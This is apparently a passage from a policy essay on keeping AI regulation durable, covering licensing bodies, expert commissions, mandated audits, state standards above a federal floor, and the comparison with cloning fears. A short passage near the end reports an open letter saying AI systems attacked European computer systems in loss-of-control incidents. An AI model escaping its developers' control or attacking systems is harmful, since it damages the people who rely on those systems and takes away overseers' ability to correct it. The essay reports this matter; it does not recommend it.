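A licensing body would require companies to get approval before training or releasing the most powerful models. Such a body can build a constituency, as Britain's embryo research authority did when scientists and patients came to rely on it. An AI licensing body's most reliable defenders might be companies that already held licences and wanted to keep out competitors, so the rule would last, but perhaps for the wrong reasons. Companies' support can also change quickly. Sam Altman asked Congress for regulation in 2023 but, as Brookings recounts, told it in May 2025 that none was needed. By September 2026 he was endorsing a slowdown.

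Some political scientists think reformers can protect an agency by writing procedures that favour their side into its founding law. Patashnik and Zelizer doubt that this works for long, because opponents usually get some of their own preferences into the same law, and later decisions can undo the original design. A hostile president could also leave a licensing body without a permanent director, as the AI testing centre is now.

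Expert commissions can help before a law passes. After Governor Newsom vetoed an AI bill, the scholars who advised him gave California a basis for a new one. But a commission has no power of its own, and its independence depends on who appoints it. Trump, for example, has asked his own council of science advisers for a report on AI's risks. The EU's advisory forum on AI depends less on one politician because its members elect its two chairs, one representing commercial interests and the other non-commercial interests.

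Independent evaluators work outside government, so an election does not remove them. If the law required audits, auditing firms would have a business to defend, and AI companies would organize their releases around the process. Patashnik thinks this kind of investment makes rules last. Without a legal requirement, a company can stop paying for audits or choose a lenient auditor. Regulators would also need enough expertise to check the auditors' work.

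Federal minimum standards could leave states free to go further, as the federal minimum wage does. Congress left that wage at $7.25 an hour for well over a decade after 2009, but about 30 states set higher ones. Under a similar AI law, a president who neglected the federal standards could not stop California from enforcing stricter ones. This arrangement would probably be the hardest of the four to undo. It would also be very hard to pass, because AI companies mainly want Congress to free them from state laws.

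### Will fears of AI fade as fears of cloning did?

Efforts to make AI rules last may be unnecessary if the fears behind the rules turn out to be temporary. In *What Dolly the sheep can teach us about regulating AI* (The Hill, 2023), Christopher Caine and David Beier argued that people became less afraid of cloning and biotechnology as the applications became familiar and useful. They credited Senator Edward Kennedy with helping to prevent excessive regulation, which in their view allowed Massachusetts to become a leader in new medicines. They also praised temporary pauses and self-regulation in gene editing, and recommended rules for particular uses of AI, written with advice from industry, rather than one centralized set. Beier, a venture capitalist and former executive at two large biotechnology companies, had an interest in this view of history, though that doesn't make it wrong.

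The argument works better for IVF and new medicines than for cloning. Nobody is known to have cloned a person, so nobody has enjoyed the benefits of reproductive cloning. Politicians in both parties still opposed it long after Dolly, and people stopped worrying mainly because what they feared did not happen. European opposition to GM crops also persisted for decades after Americans began eating them.

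AI differs from all of these because its benefits and dangers may grow together. The method that produced Dolly is no more dangerous now than in 1997. A more capable AI model can do more useful work, but also more damage if someone misuses it or its developers lose control of it. According to the open letter that Uuk described, the latest models had acquired dangerous cyberattack abilities, and AI systems had attacked European computer systems in incidents involving loss of control. Brookings expects the public to demand more regulation as harms accumulate, as it says happened with cars, television and the internet.

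A technology can become more capable without becoming more dangerous. Airliners became both faster and safer during the 20th century, but this took decades of crash investigations and binding safety rules, so their record is a poor argument for doing without either.

Legislators who don't know whether the fears will fade could require a regulator to review its tests and thresholds every year or two, loosening those that prove unnecessary and tightening others as models improve. The underlying law should stay in force even if a review is late or Congress is deadlocked. Patashnik advises making a policy as permanent as possible when its beneficiaries are scattered and poorly organized, because nobody can be relied on to campaign for its renewal.
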